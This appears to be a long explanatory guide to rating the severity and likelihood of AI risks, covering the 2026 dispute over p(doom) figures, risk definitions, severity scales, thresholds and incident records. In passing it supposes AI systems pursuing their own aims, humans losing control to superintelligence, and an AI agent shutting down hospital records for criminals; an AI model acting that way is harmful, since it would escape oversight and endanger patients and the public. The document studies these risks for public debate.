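# Rating the severity and likelihood of AI risks for public debate

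## What a risk assessment states, and why AI risk figures are disputed

An AI risk assessment describes a harm that artificial intelligence might cause and estimates how likely and how bad it would be. Engineers, epidemiologists and insurers have written such assessments for decades about reactors, outbreaks and house fires. The practice is newer for AI, and public debate mostly relies on a single percentage. People in the field call it p(doom), short for "probability of doom", meaning a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. These estimates vary widely. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, collected values as high as 99.99%, from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun said only that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

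### The dispute of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were racing to build self-improving superintelligence (AI far more capable than people, able to design its own successors) and were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act on human goals and values), replied that Coxon was right and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. His own estimate of the chance of AI killing all humans was ">10% within the next decade". A third researcher at the company, Samuel Marks, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reprinted all three posts the next morning, and Coxon's post soon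 passed 110 million views.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, discussed the 10% figure in a BBC interview. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes him as calling it "not unreasonable" and adding that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". According to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), a Chinese report of the same interview, Hinton also dismissed a figure of 1% as silly. The most charitable way to reconcile these remarks is that Hinton thinks we know enough to rule out some numbers but not enough to narrow the range to one.

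The critics objected more to the use of a percentage than to the concern behind it. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argued that most people hear a number from Anthropic's alignment lead as an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Epidemiologists in the COVID debates, by contrast, had earlier outbreaks and known biological mechanisms to work from. Gold does not object to warning people, only to attaching a probability to the warning. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called the figure "a hunch with a percent sign", and Wright (2026), in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, pointed out that no researcher at any laboratory has a formula for these odds.

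Some critics also suspected marketing, since Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Coxon left two months before any of his equity would have vested, which counters that suspicion for him but not for Hubinger, who stayed. But a motive for stating a number is weak evidence about whether the number is right.

AI risk figures are disputed partly because two audiences interpret them differently. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), people inside an AI lab can use a 10% p(doom) as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. People outside interpret it as they would if Boeing's head of safety gave the next generation of aircraft a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe.

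### Three questions that define a risk

Most risk analysts start from a definition proposed in 1981 by Stanley Kaplan and B. John Garrick, who worked on the safety of nuclear plants. They said that describing a risk means answering three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? Each set of answers describes one possible course of events. A full assessment is a list of these sets, because most technologies can go wrong in more than one way.

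Writers on AI often list its risks without discussing what it means to be a risk. A literature review of 81 texts excluded any text that did this, according to the selection rules in *Supplementary Materials (AI Risk)*. The reviewers presumably needed this rule because they had found a number of such texts.

Suppose a hospital group worries that criminals will use an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks by itself) to make its patient records unavailable for more than two days.

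That sentence describes what can happen. The severity of the harm is how bad it would be if it occurred, expressed in stated units, such as five deaths from delayed treatment and $40 million in costs. Its likelihood is the probability that it occurs within a defined period, called the horizon. A likelihood of 3% can't be interpreted without a horizon, such as the next twelve months.

The estimate also depends on a scenario, an assumed state of the world, and the 3% should change if the scenario does. Here, the scenario might be that the group keeps its present defences and AI models keep improving at their recent pace.

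An assessor might reach the 3% by starting with the base rate, which is how often events of this kind have happened before. If 200 similar hospital groups suffered 20 such shutdowns over five years, that is 20 in 1,000 hospital-years, or 2% a year. The assessor then adjusts the figure up or down for whatever has changed, such as attackers having better tools, and explains why.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the actual frequency of events. If an assessor gives a 3% probability to each of 1,000 separate possible shutdowns and about 30 occur, the assessor is well calibrated at that level. One outcome can't show whether an assessor is well calibrated. If someone estimates a 3% chance that a hospital will lose its records in a given year, the estimate isn't refuted whether or not the loss happens.

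There are rival definitions of risk. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Benthall (2026) uses one common in disaster planning: risk equals hazard times exposure times vulnerability. Hazard is the probability of the damaging event, exposure is the value of what it could damage, and vulnerability is how much of that value it would destroy. This formula is hard to apply to the Anthropic posts. Benthall argues that "AI" is too vague to be a hazard, and it is unclear what outcome would be "similarly bad" to extinction. The exposure could be the roughly eight billion people now alive, or it could also include everyone who would otherwise live before the death of the sun. The severity of the same event differs by many orders of magnitude depending on who is counted, which is an ethical question that measurement will not settle.

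Multiplying likelihood by severity gives a single number, which can be useful. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) reasons that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation. Gowers must mean 0.1 percentage points, since that figure comes from multiplying 0.001 by a world population of about 8.2 billion. A relative cut of 0.1%, starting from a 10% risk, would save about 820,000. Kaplan and Garrick preferred to keep likelihood and severity separate, because a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance can have the same product.

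### Two things "probability" can mean

A commuter whose train ran late on 30 of the last 200 working days can put the chance of a late train at 15%. This probability is an observed frequency, one count divided by another, so anyone with the same records will get the same answer.

Now suppose the commuter wonders whether a colleague will accept a job in another city. The commuter has no record of 200 identical offers to the same colleague, but after a few conversations might be 70% sure, meaning as confident as they would be of drawing a red ball from a bag in which seven of the ten balls are red. This kind of probability is a degree of belief. It can differ from person to person, so another friend of the colleague might say 50% without having miscounted anything.

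Hubinger presents his figure as a degree of belief by writing "I personally think", and Gold likewise describes it as a subjective credence "built mostly from priors and judgment", so the two sides hardly disagree about what kind of number it is. Gold accepts that such numbers help technical people compare and revise their beliefs, but objects that the public mistakes a belief for a frequency.

Shendruk supports the complaint by contrasting Hubinger's number with the odds of dying in a plane crash, which rest on a century of aviation records, and with tomorrow's chance of rain, which rests on physics and long observation. The plane crash is the better contrast, because tomorrow happens only once and nobody can count how often it has been wet. People trust a 30% chance of rain because it has rained on about 30% of the many days with that forecast. A probability for a one-off event can therefore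 earn trust if its author's past forecasts were well calibrated. Hubinger's number has no such record behind it, and it is hard to see how anyone could build one for extinction itself. This does not settle whether the number is meaningless, as the harsher critics hold.

### "Above 10% within a decade", taken apart

Hubinger's sentence specifies both an outcome and a period, which most p(doom) figures do not. According to Harford, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting accuracy, says any forecast needs an objective measure and a deadline. Hubinger's sentence has both, since the death of "all humans" is an objective measure and "within the next decade" is a deadline.

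The figures usually listed beside Hubinger's 10% estimate may not measure the same outcome. Scribner notes that "doom" means extinction to some people, and the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society to others. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Shendruk defines p(doom) as the probability of extinction, but lists Amodei at 10–25% in the same column as everyone else. Wright found that Hubinger once gave a figure of about 80% for "existential risk from AI". The drop to 10% does not necessarily mean he became more optimistic, because existential risk ordinarily includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control, and the older figure had no deadline.

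People also misreport deadlines when they repeat risk figures. Shendruk quotes Hubinger correctly but, a few lines later, gives his claim as a chance above 10% "by 2030". If the risk is the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years means an annual risk of about 1.05%, because a 98.95% chance of avoiding the outcome each year gives a 90% chance of avoiding it for all ten. The same 10% chance between September 2026 and the end of 2030 means an annual risk of about 2.4%, more than twice as high. The distortion is probably larger than that, since Hubinger called the risk from existing models low and worries about later ones, which puts most of his 10% towards the end of the ten years.

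Hubinger did not explain how AI would wipe people out, as the BBC observed in a report reproduced in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, adds that the term "AI" is too broad. Newport guesses that the fear concerns a narrow class of agents, which run for days without supervision and carry hacking tools, and that companies could simply stop building them. Even if that guess is wrong, the causal path matters because without it nobody can tell which precaution would lower the number. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) adds that a measure that helps in one scenario can make another worse. Restricting the strongest models to governments and trusted parties would guard against misuse by outsiders, but would presumably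 increase the danger if the trusted parties abused them.

Hubinger also didn't say whether his 10% assumes that governments do nothing or already allows for the chance that they act. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, added the condition "without proper safeguards", which is not in the post. The overall risk and the risk without safeguards can differ widely. To illustrate with invented numbers, if there is a 50% chance of strong safeguards, and the risk is 2% with them and 18% without, the overall risk is half of 2% plus half of 18%, or 10%. Reporting that 10% as the risk without safeguards would understate it by almost half.

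The only evidence in the post is that Anthropic has no plan for aligning a superintelligence and is not clearly on track to find one. This is a reason to worry, but it is not enough to support an estimate of 10% rather than 3% or 40%.

The figure ">10%" also gives no range. It is a lower bound, so 11%, 90% and Hubinger's old 80% all satisfy it. Maxwell's headline drops the ">" sign, which turns the bound into an estimate. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI in 2023, gave a range of 5% to 50%. Listeners can learn more from that about how unsure he is, although it sounds evasive.

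Holding a reply on X to the standard of a safety report would be unfair, but the reply's omissions start to matter when legislators and journalists use it as one.

### Who assesses AI risk, and for what

Governments assess AI to decide what to regulate and what to prepare for. Britain's AI Security Institute tests the capabilities and risks of advanced models. Maxwell reports that the institute examined OpenAI's most powerful model before its public release. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards that others can draw on. It includes an entry on Coxon's departure, *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026).

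Developers assess their own models to decide whether to release them and with what safeguards. In its August 2026 safety report, Anthropic said the risk of catastrophic harm from highly capable AI doing research and development by itself was low, but that it was less confident of this than before. Because developers are judging their own models, outsiders need to see the reasoning as well as the rating.

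Academic and independent researchers mostly want to compare risks and find out where experts disagree. Scribner reproduces a chart from one such project, by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, in which experts estimate the likelihood of several catastrophic harms. The estimates specify a period, 2025 to 2030, and a scenario, in which business continues on its current path. Insurers have the most practical use for risk assessments because they need a likelihood and a size of loss to set a premium. If they can get neither, they may exclude AI from the policy.

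### The steps of the work

1. State the risk as a definite event, with a horizon and a scenario, and set a severity scale, which is a ladder of levels of harm tied to examples such as numbers of deaths or sums of money.
2. Estimate the likelihood from what has already happened, using records of incidents and the results of tests on AI systems.
3. Estimate it again from a model of how the harm would come about, step by step.
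4. Put the same question to a panel of experts under a formal procedure.
5. Put it to forecasters with good records and to AI forecasting models, and find out why the answers differ.
6. Decide how much weight a probability can bear when the event has never happened.
7. Combine likelihood with severity, and judge whether the result is tolerable.
8. Publish the definition, the estimates, the evidence, the assumptions and the disagreements together in a fixed format, the risk profile.
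9. Use the profile in public debate, and revise it when the evidence changes.

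## Stating the risk and setting a severity scale

### Choosing which risks to rate

A list of AI risks collected from colleagues will be long, and several entries will describe the same worry in different words. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) sorts 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks into a common scheme. It classifies each risk by how it arises (whether a human or an AI causes it, whether on purpose, and whether before or after the system's release) and by domain. There are seven domains, such as privacy and security or malicious use, which divide into 24 subdomains, such as fraud, power centralization and environmental harm.

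Nobody can estimate likelihoods for 1,725 risks, but an assessor can go through 24 subdomains in an afternoon and ask whether each could cause a harm that matters to whoever commissioned the work. This mainly helps the assessor catch omissions. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) found in *The AI Risk Repository*, using a slightly smaller version of the database, that the average source document covered 8 of the 24 subdomains and the most thorough covered 19. An assessor who takes a list from a single document will therefore probably miss most of the subdomains.

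The number of entries in a subdomain is a poor guide to its importance, because it measures how much people have written about a risk, which depends on what is easy to observe and fashionable to study. Exposure to toxic content accounted for 8% of the entries, while competitive dynamics, meaning races between developers or states, accounted for 1%. Yet *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on the 24 subdomains in a Delphi study (a survey in several anonymous rounds) and found that competitive dynamics was among the five most severe risks.

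The subdomains also overlap. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers deliberate use of AI to do harm, while "dangerous capabilities" covers what AI systems can do, whether the harm comes from misuse, accident or the system's own aims. An AI that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs in both, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. Competitive dynamics and governance failure overlap with other subdomains for a different reason, which is that they make other harms more likely. If a developer skips safety tests to beat a rival and its model then enables a cyberattack, that one disaster could appear under three or four subdomains.

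Overlap between risks matters little when each is considered separately, but it makes totals unreliable. The experts gave 18 of the 24 subdomains at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. Adding those chances gives at least 180%, which is impossible for a probability. Treating them as independent gives at least about an 85% chance of one or more catastrophes, since 0.9 to the 18th power is about 0.15. If all 18 described the same disaster, the chance would be 21.5%, the figure for dangerous capabilities, the likeliest of them. We can't tell from the published figures which answer is closest, and Saeri and colleagues warn that they did not ask for the joint probability and that the outcomes are probably correlated.

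An assessor can avoid most of this by using the subdomains only as a checklist, writing down definite events, and listing each event only once. To estimate the chance that at least one of several events happens, the assessor should define that as a separate question and estimate it directly.

### Choices that make a risk rateable

Topics such as "fraud" and "dangerous capabilities" can't be given a probability until someone defines the risk more precisely. That means deciding which outcome counts, what counts as caused by AI, which period and scenario apply, and whether the harm must come from one event or may build up from many.

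The outcome needs a threshold that an outsider could check, such as 50 deaths or $100 billion in losses. It also needs a place, since losses in one country are smaller than losses worldwide. A threshold in money needs a price year too, because inflation makes a fixed dollar amount easier to reach even if nothing gets worse. At 2% inflation, $100 billion in 2050 would buy what about $62 billion buys in 2026.

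*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) offers a workable test for causation. Hoffmann and Frase wrote the paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), after colleagues there had spent a year classifying about 100 AI incidents. A harm counts as an AI harm if it would not have occurred had the AI been absent or behaved differently. The AI need not malfunction or be the only cause. Hoffmann and Frase exclude a 2017 crash in Delhi, in which a driverless metro train hit a wall because staff had failed to apply the brakes after maintenance. The train ran on AI, but the AI did not contribute to the crash. They include the self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, because the car's model struggled to recognise jaywalkers as pedestrians.

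This test suits crashes better than crimes that AI merely makes easier. If a model wrote the email that tricked a pensioner, often nobody can say whether the pensioner would have kept the money had a person written it. The FBI recorded $20.877 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). Only about $893 million of reported losses came from AI-enabled fraud, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. The true figure is presumably higher, since many victims can't tell whether a criminal used AI. Even so, counting every cybercrime as AI-related gives a starting figure 23 times as large as counting only the labelled cases.

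Saeri and colleagues chose a five-year horizon because it was short enough for experts to draw on visible trends and long enough for a jump in AI capabilities. A longer horizon covers more of what people fear but requires imagining technology that does not exist yet.

Scenarios can describe policy or technology. Saeri and colleagues varied policy. In one scenario organisations and governments carry on as they are, and in the other they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" against AI risks. They kept the description short because a specific figure, such as a percentage of GDP, might have anchored the answers. They acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies as a result. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular survey of experts and forecasters called LEAP, varied the speed of AI progress. An estimate for rapid progress and an estimate for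 unchanged policy can differ without conflicting, and neither can be used in place of the other.

The hospital group's worry already has an outcome, a time horizon and a scenario. Before a panel could rate it, the group would also need a rule for causation, such as requiring investigators to conclude that an AI agent carried out the break-in. The group should also specify that the two days must be consecutive, so that several short outages totaling two days don't count as a shutdown. People could agree on a vaguer statement more easily, mainly because each person could interpret it differently.

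### Before safeguards, after safeguards, and added by AI

Suppose the hospital group would face a 12% chance of such a shutdown in 2027 without its backups and network monitoring, but faces a 3% chance with them. Risk managers call the 12% chance the inherent risk and the 3% chance the residual risk. The inherent risk is useful for deciding whether a defence is worth its price, while the residual risk describes the danger patients actually face.

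A third quantity is the risk that AI adds to existing risk, often called marginal risk. Criminals shut down hospitals before they had AI agents. Suppose the group would face a 2% chance of a shutdown if criminals had only older methods, but faces a 3% chance of a shutdown by an agent plus a 0.5% chance of one by older methods when criminals have both. The total is then 3.5%, so AI adds 1.5 percentage points. This is half of the 3% chance of a shutdown by an agent, because some of the criminals who use agents would otherwise have attacked by older methods.

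People in public arguments often pick whichever of these figures suits them, citing the 3% if they want a model restricted and the 1.5 points if they want it released. Both figures can be correct. The added risk is the relevant one for deciding whether to release a model, since withholding the model would not remove the danger that was there before. The total risk matters for deciding how much to spend on backups, because a victim faces the same ransom whoever wrote the code.

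The Delphi study's "business as usual" estimates already account for every safeguard now in place, so they are not estimates of the risk before safeguards.

One way to estimate the added risk is to ask the same people about two levels of AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert expected the losses reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. The $24 billion difference is an estimate of what faster progress would add. It excludes AI's contribution in the slow scenario, where models are still capable assistants, so it doesn't cover all AI-enabled crime.

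### One event or a running total

A loss of $100 billion could come from a single disaster, such as a stock market crash or the failure of a national power grid, or from five years of ordinary crime. The FBI recorded $20.877 billion in losses to Americans from cyber-enabled crime for 2025. Five years at that rate would total about $104 billion.

Losses are likely to increase. They rose 26% in 2025, and at that rate the running total from the start of 2025 would pass $100 billion during the fourth year. Even in the slow-progress scenario, the LEAP experts' median forecasts were $25 billion for 2026, $35 billion for 2028 and $46 billion for 2031. Filling in the missing years along a straight line gives a total of about $171 billion for 2026 to 2030. So "$100 billion in losses from cybercrime by 2030" is close to certain if it means a running total, but a single attack of that size would be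 many times larger than any one crime in the FBI's figures.

The rule for causation also matters here. Five years of AI-enabled fraud at the 2025 level of $893 million would total about $4.5 billion. Depending on both choices, the same crimes could count as nearly certain to pass the threshold or as far below it.

The Delphi study is ambiguous about whether a catastrophe must be a single event. According to MIT FutureTech, the experts were asked "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" from a given risk over the next five years. That wording doesn't require a single event. Saeri and colleagues also raised their financial threshold for catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks were already doing more than $10 billion of damage a year, which would be an odd reason if yearly losses did not count. The natural reading is therefore that the harm is cumulative.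 However, Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) described a catastrophic outcome as "an event" with such losses. Some of the experts may also have pictured a single disaster, and the averages can't show how many did.

Laws also differ in whether they count related incidents together. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the developers of the most advanced models, uses thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, point out that it has no provision for adding incidents together. Under the European Union's rules for financial firms, a bank must judge computer failures that share a root cause as one incident.

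Gomez and colleagues tested their reporting criteria on ten incidents. In one, people used the image generator in Grok, a chatbot made by xAI, to produce sexualised pictures of others without their consent, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. Gomez and colleagues thought that a single image might merit a 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale and would never trigger an alarm. The case met the criteria only because they allowed incidents with a common cause to be grouped. The severity of the group is less clear. Gomez and colleagues put the combined harm at 4 to 5 in one passage, but report in another that it scored no higher than 3 in any single category. Grouping allows incidents to be counted together, but assessors still have to judge how many small harms add up to a large one.

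Some harms can't be counted as incidents. OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, showed signs linked to psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. This harm has no start date or end point, and many of these people would have been unwell without a chatbot. Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from banks, which expect some fraud every month and raise an alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. Using this method, a risk statement would describe a change in a rate, such as the share of affected users doubling within two years. This works only if companies measure the rate in the same way and keep publishing it, which they do not yet do.

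The choice between events and totals can also explain figures that seem to contradict each other. The Delphi experts gave environmental harm a 12% chance of reaching the catastrophic level even with new safeguards. An older version of MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which applies a severity scale to reported incidents, contained only one incident with more than negligible direct damage to the environment. The tracker rates incidents one at a time, but the electricity use of data centres causes harm gradually, without an incident to report.

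### Severity scales in use

Once the outcome is clearly defined, a severity scale lets assessors compare it with other outcomes. Each level needs anchors, which are examples or quantities that mark where it begins. Without them, two assessors may rate the same outcome "serious" and "moderate" because they understand the levels differently, and the average of their ratings means little.

A scale should also separate harm that happened from harm that nearly happened. OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) classes actual harm as an incident, a serious incident or a disaster, and potential harm as a hazard or a serious hazard. Hoffmann and Frase likewise distinguish harm events from harm issues, where harm could reasonably have occurred, and treat near misses as the most pressing kind of issue.

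The CSET AI Harm Framework of Hoffmann and Frase is the usual starting point for AI severity scales, although it contains no severity levels. It supplies types of harm, divided into tangible ones that an outsider can verify (injury, financial loss, damage to property, infrastructure or the environment) and intangible ones (harmful content, unequal treatment, and violations of privacy, rights or democratic norms). Hoffmann and Frase left severity to later work. CSET's earlier taxonomy, which AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* preserves, did have a scale:

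- Negligible: a minor inconvenience or expense, easily put right.
- Minor: limited damage to property, social stability, the political system or civil liberties.
- Moderate: injuries but no deaths, or a material effect on finances, property, politics or liberties.
- Severe: a small number of people gravely injured or killed, or significant disruption across a region or country.
- Critical: many people killed, or serious disruption across a country or the world.

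Every level above negligible in that scale also includes harm that almost happened, so a car that narrowly misses a pedestrian can receive the same grade as one that kills. This builds a judgement of likelihood into the severity rating. An assessor who then multiplies severity by likelihood counts likelihood twice, which distorts the result.

Simon Mylius, a researcher on AI incidents, replaced some of the adjectives with quantities. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes his scale, which runs from 1 to 5 in each of ten areas based on CSET's types of harm. A language model applies it to every report in the AI Incident Database. The model first summarises an incident and identifies the harms, then rates their severity in a separate step using only that structured information, because commentary in the original reports had distorted its ratings. Spot checks suggested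 that about 20% of incidents had a rating one or two points away from a human's, and two points is a large error on a five-point scale. These differences were more common in areas such as rights, where the levels depend on wording, than in areas with numbers. MIT's current *AI Incident Tracker* uses a later version of the scale with 13 areas, adding psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's ability to know what is true) and child sexual exploitation.

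Saeri and colleagues adapted the work of CSET and Mylius for their Delphi study and published the full rubric. It has five severity levels in ten areas, and five of those areas appear here in shortened form.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Infrastructure | Democratic norms | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | Brief local outage | At most slight irregularities | At most a contained leak of basic data |
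| 2 Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000–$1 million | City-wide power cut | Election interference, widespread misinformation | Up to 1,000 people identifiable |
| 3 Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million–$100 million | Hospitals unable to function | Systematic voter suppression | Up to 1 million people identifiable |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million–$10 billion | Several cities without power | Authoritarian takeover | More than 1 million people affected |
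| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion–$10 trillion or more | Several countries without power | Global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule | Total surveillance, or no privacy anywhere |

The other five areas are property damage, environmental damage, toxic content, unequal treatment, and human and civil rights.

The scale has no level for a loss between $10 billion and $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues created this gap when, after a pilot, they raised the start of the catastrophic level but left the end of the severe level unchanged. An expert who expected a $50 billion loss had to round it up to catastrophic or down to severe. The gap matters in practice because it includes losses such as the nearly $21 billion in cybercrime that the FBI recorded in a single year. Extending the severe level to $100 billion would have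 closed the gap.

The levels also differ in width. The severe level covers a hundredfold range in money but a ten-thousandfold range in deaths, from 100 to a million, so an explosion in one factory and a war can get the same rating. The catastrophic level runs from one million deaths to human extinction, or about eight billion deaths, so reading the study's catastrophic probabilities as p(doom) estimates would be badly misleading.

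Some anchors at the same level do not seem equally severe. Election interference is rated minor, as are serious injuries without deaths, and the extinction of a species is rated as severe as the deaths of several hundred thousand people. Saeri and colleagues raise a similar doubt about the top of the scale, suggesting that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

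These mismatches affected the results because, according to MIT FutureTech, the experts were to use the highest level when a risk could cause several types of harm. A risk therefore counts as catastrophic if it reaches level 5 in any of ten areas. Two experts could both answer 15% while one was thinking of a financial crash and the other of a surveillance state, and their answers would be averaged as if they agreed.

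### The price per death in a threshold

Many thresholds can be met by either a set number of deaths or a set amount of financial damage. Anyone who uses such a threshold treats the two amounts as equally bad, at least for the purpose of meeting it, so dividing the money by the deaths gives an implied price per death.

| Threshold | Implied price per death |
|---|---|
| 1 million deaths or $100 billion (Saeri and colleagues) | $100,000 |
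| 100,000 deaths or $220 billion | $2.2 million |
| 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage (SB 53) | $20 million |
| 1,000 deaths or $200 billion (a question on the forecasting site Metaculus) | $200 million |
| 50 deaths or $100 billion (Forecasting Research Institute) | $2 billion |

The highest price is 20,000 times the lowest. For comparison, US government agencies have generally used a little over $10 million per death when deciding whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

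The Forecasting Research Institute presumably chose 50 deaths or $100 billion so that its question would resolve "yes" after either a deadly accident or a huge financial loss, not because it values a life at $2 billion. But the ratio determines which half of the threshold is easier to reach. One airliner crash can cause 50 deaths, so an estimate for that threshold is mainly about deaths. With a threshold of a million deaths or $100 billion, the financial loss is much easier to reach, and an estimate may reflect the risk of expensive disasters more than deadly ones.

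The implied price of a death changes even within the Delphi rubric. The substantial level begins at one casualty or $1 million, and the severe level at 100 deaths or $100 million, so both imply $1 million per death. At the catastrophic level the price falls to $100,000, and before the pilot it would have been $10,000. A consistent price of $1 million would put the financial threshold for catastrophe at $1 trillion, and a price of $10 million would raise it to $10 trillion.

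Three invented disasters show how this affects comparisons. Each row is a single event, and the first column of answers is based only on the Delphi rubric's criteria for deaths and money.

| Disaster | 1 million deaths or $100 billion | 100,000 deaths or $220 billion | 50 deaths or $100 billion | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail control failure: 200 deaths, $500 million | No | No | Yes | Yes |
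| Market crash: no deaths, $150 billion, no property damage | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Outbreak in a poor region: 300,000 deaths, $80 billion | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under the Delphi numbers, the market crash is a catastrophe and the outbreak that kills 300,000 people is not. Changing the threshold to 100,000 deaths or $220 billion reverses both classifications. The outbreak also shows that any threshold based on money is biased, because a disaster in a poor country destroys less wealth and so has to kill more people to count as a catastrophe.

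Some estimates can still be checked against each other. Any single event that causes a million deaths or $100 billion in losses also causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in losses. If the horizon, scenario and rule for causation are the same, a forecaster's probability for the looser threshold can't be lower than for the stricter one. But a threshold of one million deaths or $100 billion can't be ranked this way against one of 100,000 deaths or $220 billion, because each includes disasters that the other excludes. A person could consistently give either one the higher probability, so a chart comparing one forecaster's percentage for the first with another's for the second wouldn't show who was more worried.

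A threshold that uses "or" also misses harm that falls just short on both measures. A disaster with 900,000 deaths and $90 billion in losses meets neither half of the Delphi threshold. Manifold's prediction market question *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* avoids this by counting each death as $10 million of damage, so 60 deaths and $500 million in losses add up to $1.1 billion and meet the threshold. Some people will find it distasteful to put a dollar value on a death, but a stated value is easier to criticise than one readers have to work out for themselves.

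A simpler solution is to ask about deaths and money separately. The survey would collect one probability for at least 50 deaths and another for at least $100 billion in losses. This takes little longer than collecting a single probability, and readers who dislike the implied price of a life can ignore it.

### Whether rights, democracy and deaths can share a scale

Critics object to putting such different harms on one scale, because doing so means deciding, for example, how many deaths equal the suppression of an election. Saeri and colleagues ask almost the same question about their own rubric and do not answer it. People who agree on every fact can still disagree on the answer, because they disagree about what matters. Gomez and colleagues call the problem "implicit commensuration", meaning that a shared scale treats unlike harms as comparable without anyone arguing that they are. They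 add that thresholds favour harms that are easy to count, such as deaths and property damage, over harms such as distress and loss of dignity, even when governments plainly regard the latter as severe.

The intangible areas are also harder to rate consistently. Hoffmann and Frase found that CSET's annotators agreed most readily about deaths and argued more about intangible harm. They mention a Scottish football club whose AI camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball and so missed the match. People could disagree about whether this harmed the fans, harmed the referee, or was merely annoying. If they can't agree on whether a harm occurred, they are unlikely to agree on whether to rate it a 2 or a 3.

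The best reply is that each area can have its own severity scale. Mylius takes this approach and does not claim that levels in different areas are equivalent. A 4 for privacy is worse than a 3 for privacy, but we can't infer from the ratings how it compares with a 4 for physical harm. Such a scale can still show whether a risk is growing, whether a safeguard reduces it, and where two assessors disagree.

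This reply holds only if nobody combines the ratings. The Delphi rubric was adapted from the Mylius scale, but its instruction to use the highest level in any area requires the equivalence that Mylius disclaims. Leaving the areas uncombined also creates a problem. Gomez and colleagues found that two of their ten incidents scored 3 in several areas, and they had no rule for deciding whether several 3s were as bad as a 4.

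A government also can't use separate ratings alone to decide whether to spend its next million on election security or on hospital defences. Someone has to compare the two, and refusing to put numbers on the comparison only hides how they made it. But the comparison is a political decision, so it makes sense for assessors to supply separate ratings and for accountable people to weigh them publicly.

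The hospital shutdown would have such a row. On the Delphi rubric, its five deaths are level 3 for physical harm, its $40 million in costs are level 3 for financial loss, and a hospital that can't function is level 3 for infrastructure. If the criminals also copied the records of two million patients, privacy would be level 4. A board that saw 3, 3, 3 and 4 would know how severe each kind of harm was. Under the highest-level rule, the shutdown would get a single 4, the same grade as an attack that killed half a million people.

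## Estimating likelihood from incidents and tests

### Records of AI harm

To estimate how often AI causes a given harm, an assessor can start with three public records. The AI Incident Database collects media reports of AI mishaps and numbers each incident. It had reached Incident 1618 by the end of July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). The MIT AI Incident Tracker classifies the same incidents, so its count is not independent. The OECD monitor draws on news outlets directly and is much larger, with about 19,565 incidents and hazards in a listing that runs to December 2026.

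The OECD's total is twelve times as large partly because it includes hazards as well as actual harm. The OECD also defines harm broadly. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) counts any event in which AI "directly or indirectly" leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. Rights include intellectual property, so a Dutch data company's lawsuit against OpenAI over training data is one entry, just as a fatal crash would be.

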